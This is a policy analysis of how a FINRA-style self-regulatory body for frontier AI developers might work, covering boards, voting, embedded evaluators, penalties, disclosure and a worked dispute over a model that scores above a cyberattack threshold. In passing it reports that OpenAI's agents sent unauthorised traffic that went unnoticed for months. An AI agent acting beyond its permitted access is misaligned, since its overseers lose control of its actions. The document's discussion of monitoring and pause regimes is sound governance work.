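*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed charter. A federal agency would supervise a self-regulatory organisation, approve its rules and step in if it failed to act. The system's independence would come from the organisation's board, whose members the president could not dismiss. Every model would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only its developer used it.

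The developers also disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed compulsory government tests before release. The testers could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails testing.

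| Design | Who writes the standards | Who tests or audits | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body | The same body, with federal agencies | Oversees the body, and may later make passing a condition of sale |
| Council on Foreign Relations | A body with no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Helps sharpen tests without writing them |
| Gadinis | A full-time independent board | Auditors | In the accounting model, can veto board members |
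| Thomas | The organisation's staff and board | Its separate enforcement staff | Approves rules, hears appeals and imposes the heaviest penalties |

Most of these designs would not have their full force until Congress acted. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and presents structured safety talks as a stopgap until the federal government provides leadership. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each developer start alone by publishing who can stop a model and who answers for letting it continue. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

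### Who sits, and whether outsiders hold a majority

A board of five chief executives could commit their companies immediately. But each executive would have a stake in every ruling, and the leading developer would usually face four rivals that gain when it stops. Outsiders would be fairer judges, though they can't commit a company to anything, and a company they rule against may leave.

Thomas would give outsiders two or three more seats than the industry, which is a thin margin. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors by Thomas's count, so a united industry needs only two public governors to win a vote. The method of appointment therefore matters as much as the number of seats. Under Thomas's plan, a new outsider would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting outsiders, and would serve for more than four years. Requiring support from both groups should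 produce outsiders whom both respect, but it also lets the companies reject their sharpest critics.

Someone must also decide which companies have to join. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that members should not control this, because a body with only a handful of developers is easy to capture. Members could set the threshold for joining to keep a challenger from voting or to burden a start-up with costs. Thomas would begin with developers of models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations and let the supervising agency change the threshold later.

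Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. These seats could make a ruling more acceptable abroad, but could also slow meetings and add people who might leak a secret.

### What the board may decide, and what triggers a decision

A board that only writes tests asks little of its members and is unlikely to drive any away. A board that can block releases protects customers but has no say over dangerous models inside a company, such as the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Power over training and internal use would cover those models, but it would also give developers more reason not to join.

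Amodei's November essay asks for legislation that would let authorities halt a model's release, training or internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

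A waiting period is easy to check because it has a start and an end. Deciding which models are capable enough to need one is harder. A limit on computing power would be simpler, but Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified agency. His essay doesn't propose specific thresholds.

Members should agree on the trigger, whatever it is, before anyone knows whom it will affect. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount chosen in advance. An incident could also be a trigger, but people would argue about which incidents count. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

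Test scores leave less room for argument, but they vary by chance. Suppose a developer must stop if its model succeeds in at least 20 of 100 simulated attacks. A model with a long-run success rate of 15 percent would still reach 20 about one time in ten. With 500 attacks and the same 20 percent threshold, that false alarm would happen less than one time in a hundred. More runs take more time and computing power, so a board might use a short test to flag a possible breach and a longer one to decide whether the developer must stop.

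### The voting rule and the default

The board needs one kind of vote to adopt a rule and another to apply it to a particular company. Unanimity suits adopting rules, despite the risk of holdouts, because members can leave. It would be useless for applying a rule, since the company under examination could block every finding against it. A few outsiders deciding by majority can rule quickly, but the members must then trust people they cannot outvote.

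The default matters most while a question is open. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model once the testers' time ran out, so an understaffed agency would hardly restrain anyone. A developer could add to the delay by handing over documents late. If the model must wait until the testers finish, the developer has a reason to help them. But slow testers, or rivals with influence over them, could then hold back a safe model, so an automatic stop also needs a quick hearing.

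### How embedded evaluators work

Embedded evaluators work inside the company throughout the year, so they can notice a dangerous capability while a model is still in training. An ordinary tester usually sees a model only shortly before release, and an auditor may visit only once a year.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. The team has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who study the risk of models behaving in unintended ways (UA.News' *Anthropic grants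 six METR researchers employee-level access*).

METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

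These terms were difficult to negotiate. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on its access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

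The main weakness of the arrangement is that the developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, still thinks METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent (Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The American Conservative says METR claims to take no money from AI companies but receives some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

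Such ties give rivals and critics a reason to doubt METR's favourable findings, though they do not show that METR has softened any. Direct payment could be a stronger influence. The American Conservative also claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If so, the people who manage that contract have a large account to protect.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of rotating examiners, while six people will struggle to keep up with a frontier developer's documents. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's legal backing, so it can publish but cannot order anyone to stop.

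Giving evaluators access to a developer's records doesn't guarantee that they will detect problems quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator reading the same records might have taken just as long.

A joint body would still need evaluators to report directly to the other members, who cannot wait for a long published assessment. The body would also have to choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund. Thomas suggests raising such money through a charge on companies that sell computing power. This would weaken any one developer's financial influence, but a compulsory charge needs a statute.

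### What a breach costs, and how a member appeals or leaves

Bad publicity is the easiest penalty to impose and needs no contract, but a developer may ignore it if breaking the rules would give it a valuable enough lead over competitors. A deposit that the developer forfeits for a violation is a more certain penalty if violations are detected quickly. Cutting off access to computing power directly limits the forbidden activity, but this works only if the developer rents its computers and the law allows the provider to refuse service.

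A board needs small penalties for small breaches, because members will hesitate to accuse one another if the only punishment is ruinous. Thomas would let the organisation order extra tests or closer monitoring on its own, but leave suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency. A voluntary board has no such agency, so it would have to write the heavier penalties into contracts too.

Appeals under Thomas's plan would follow much the same route as FINRA's. This route protects a developer from an unfair rival, but an appeal could outlast the model it concerns. Arbitration would be faster if the arbitrator considered only whether the panel had followed the rules, but a mistaken technical judgement might then stand.

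A member must also be able to leave, since few companies would sign a permanent contract about a technology that changes every few months. But a member that can resign on the day it loses a ruling is not bound by that ruling. A notice period solves this if the limits, the inspections and the deposit stay in place until the period ends, but a very long one would discourage companies from joining.

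### What to publish, and when

The board must publish enough for outsiders to notice if it lapses or favours its members, without exposing trade secrets or dangerous methods. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide findings into public ratings, details that only the company sees, and classified descriptions of dangerous capabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor the full record of each decision and the public a summary. The names of employees who objected would stay confidential. A record's contents could be kept secret, but the fact that it exists would always be disclosed.

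The schedule below applies these ideas to a joint body of developers.

| Time | What all members receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before adopting a rule | Full draft | Full draft, with a chance to object |
| Within one day of a finding | The test, the score and the threshold | A warning if anyone outside is in danger |
| On the day of a ruling | Ruling and full reasons, without trade secrets | The company's name, the votes and a summary of the reasons |
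| 90 days after a ruling | Evaluators' report, without trade secrets | The same report, without dangerous details |
| Two years after a leaders' meeting | Nothing new, since they already hold the minutes | The minutes |

Members need a finding quickly to check their own models, while the public can wait two weeks for a ruling if nobody outside is in danger. The two-year delay in releasing the minutes lets leaders bargain frankly. It is shorter than the Federal Reserve's five years because a decision about AI may matter for less time. Courts could still demand the minutes earlier.

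### An illustrative charter

The following charter is an illustration that combines parts of the published designs with practices from cartels, treaties and other industries. Nobody has proposed or tested it as a whole. It assumes five developers and a legal exemption that covers agreed delays.

1. The chief executives meet in private every month, with lawyers present and an agenda fixed in advance. They negotiate the rules and adopt them unanimously for a year at a time. As Mondaq advises for talks of this kind, they keep the subject narrow and limit what they reveal about their commercial plans.
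2. A panel of three outsiders applies the rules by majority vote. It cannot change them. An outside committee nominates the panellists, who need approval from four of the five companies and serve one six-year term.
3. The panel appoints the evaluators, moves each team to a different company every year and pays them from a fund that members fill in advance. Evaluators report every finding to the panel, then to all five members within a day.
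4. Each member leaves a deposit worth three months' profit with a neutral bank. In the earlier example, this would deter a breach that stayed hidden for three months but not for six. A forfeited deposit goes to public research, so no rival gains from an accusation.
5. Each member signs a contract with its own cloud supplier, which must stop running a particular model if the panel rules that the member is training or using it in breach. A member with its own data centres leaves a double deposit instead.
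6. A member may appeal to an arbitrator within five days of a ruling. It may resign with 90 days' notice, during which it remains subject to the rules.

The charter also requires a yearly rehearsal, because Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. The panel picks a member at random and has it stop a training run for 24 hours while evaluators watch.

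The members begin with one rule, which sets the same threshold for all of them. If a model, with its safeguards off, succeeds in at least 20 percent of simulated attacks on a company network, its developer stops training it and uses it only for safety work. Training may resume when evaluators confirm that the developer has secured the model against theft and that its monitoring catches at least 95 percent of planted attacks.

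### A disputed finding, day by day

Company C is about three months ahead of its nearest rival. On day 0, evaluators run 100 simulated attacks with its newest model and 26 succeed. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the model's true success rate could still be below 20 percent.

The other members hear of the result on day 1. C stops training the model, although nobody has confirmed the finding. The evaluators send details of the attacks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, because other companies may have the same weaknesses. C's rivals have a week to test their own best models, and each may continue until it reaches the threshold. The other members can therefore catch up with C, but they can't overtake it without breaking the rule.

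C files its objection on day 3. In 11 of the 26 successful attacks, the model used a password that somebody had left in a test file by mistake. If the panel ignores those runs, the score is 15 out of 89, or 17 percent.

On day 5 the panel hears C and the evaluators in a closed session. It agrees that the test was faulty but rejects C's calculation, which removes only successes, because the model might have found another way in during some of those 11 runs. The panel orders 500 new attacks on a repaired test, run by evaluators who normally work at another member. C's engineers may first check the test for leftover passwords.

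By day 12 the new team has finished. The model succeeded 120 times, or 24 percent, with a margin of error of about four points.

On day 14, the panel rules against C by two votes to one. The dissenting panellist believes the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. That may be true, but the panel has no power to change the threshold, so the question goes to the chief executives. The public learns C's name, how each panellist voted and why.

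C appeals on day 19 because one panellist once advised a rival. The pause continues during the appeal. At the monthly meeting on day 20, the chief executives discuss whether the test is realistic and agree to improve it for future models. They leave C's result alone, since changing a threshold for one company would encourage the next to ask for the same. One rival offers C its monitoring software, which could help C restart sooner. Leaders are better placed than a panel to arrange this kind of help. The lawyers stop the discussion when it turns to release dates.

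The arbitrator rejects the appeal on day 28 because the panellist had disclosed the work before appointment and C had not objected then. On day 45, evaluators confirm that C meets the conditions, and it resumes training. It has lost 44 days, about as long as the minimum delay Anthropic chose for itself in November.

If C had instead defied the ruling on day 15, evaluators would have noticed the training run almost at once, and the cloud supplier would have shut it down within a day or two. The bank would have handed over the deposit after the arbitrator's decision. These losses should deter a company that expects to compete for years, but they might not deter one that owns its data centres and expects to win the whole contest within three months.

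### Where the charter could fail

A developer outside the group might pull ahead while C waits. Townhall estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A 44-day pause would use up more than a third of that lead. The charter could let four members suspend the threshold if an outsider had already passed it. That would make members less likely to resign, but one reckless outsider could end restraint for everyone.

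A statute could reduce this danger. Thomas would bar cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign model in the United States unless the self-regulatory organisation had certified the version sold there. Thomas concedes that this would work better on businesses than on individuals, who can get around a block. It would also do little about a foreign developer that kept its best model for internal use.

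Two members could work together against another member. They could not impose a rule on it, because adopting a rule requires a unanimous vote, but they could refuse to renew an expiring threshold unless it accepted a test that suited their own models. The charter could let four members extend an expiring rule for 90 days, which would overcome one holdout but not two. Members are more likely to pair up when one owns part of the other. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to aicentral, so the two companies should share one vote if both join.

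Two members might also work together to hide a breach. If one rented computing power to the other under a false description, the evaluators at each company would see only part of the training run. The panel could look for this by comparing one member's purchases with the other's sales, but only if the evaluators are allowed to inspect contracts as well as models.

An evaluator could come to favour the company it examines, perhaps because its staff hope to work there. Reassigning evaluators each year and barring their staff from taking jobs with members for two years would help. The panel could also have a second team repeat one test in four, chosen at random. If an evaluator falsified one result every three months, there would then be a 68 percent chance that the second team would repeat at least one of those tests within a year. Repeat tests would still miss problems that neither team could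 detect, and the panel itself might grow too friendly with the companies.

A government might object to a developer continuing its work or to it pausing. After the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and Thomas notes that informal negotiations have since lifted both restrictions. Officials who fear losing a lead to China could just as easily press C to keep training during its pause. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, the Justice Department could also ask a court to end the pause.

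No contract can override a valid legal order, so the charter should excuse a member that receives one in writing. The panel would then announce that the order exists, even if its contents are secret. A telephone call from an official would not excuse a member, but a company that depends on government contracts or export licences might obey the call anyway and forfeit its deposit.
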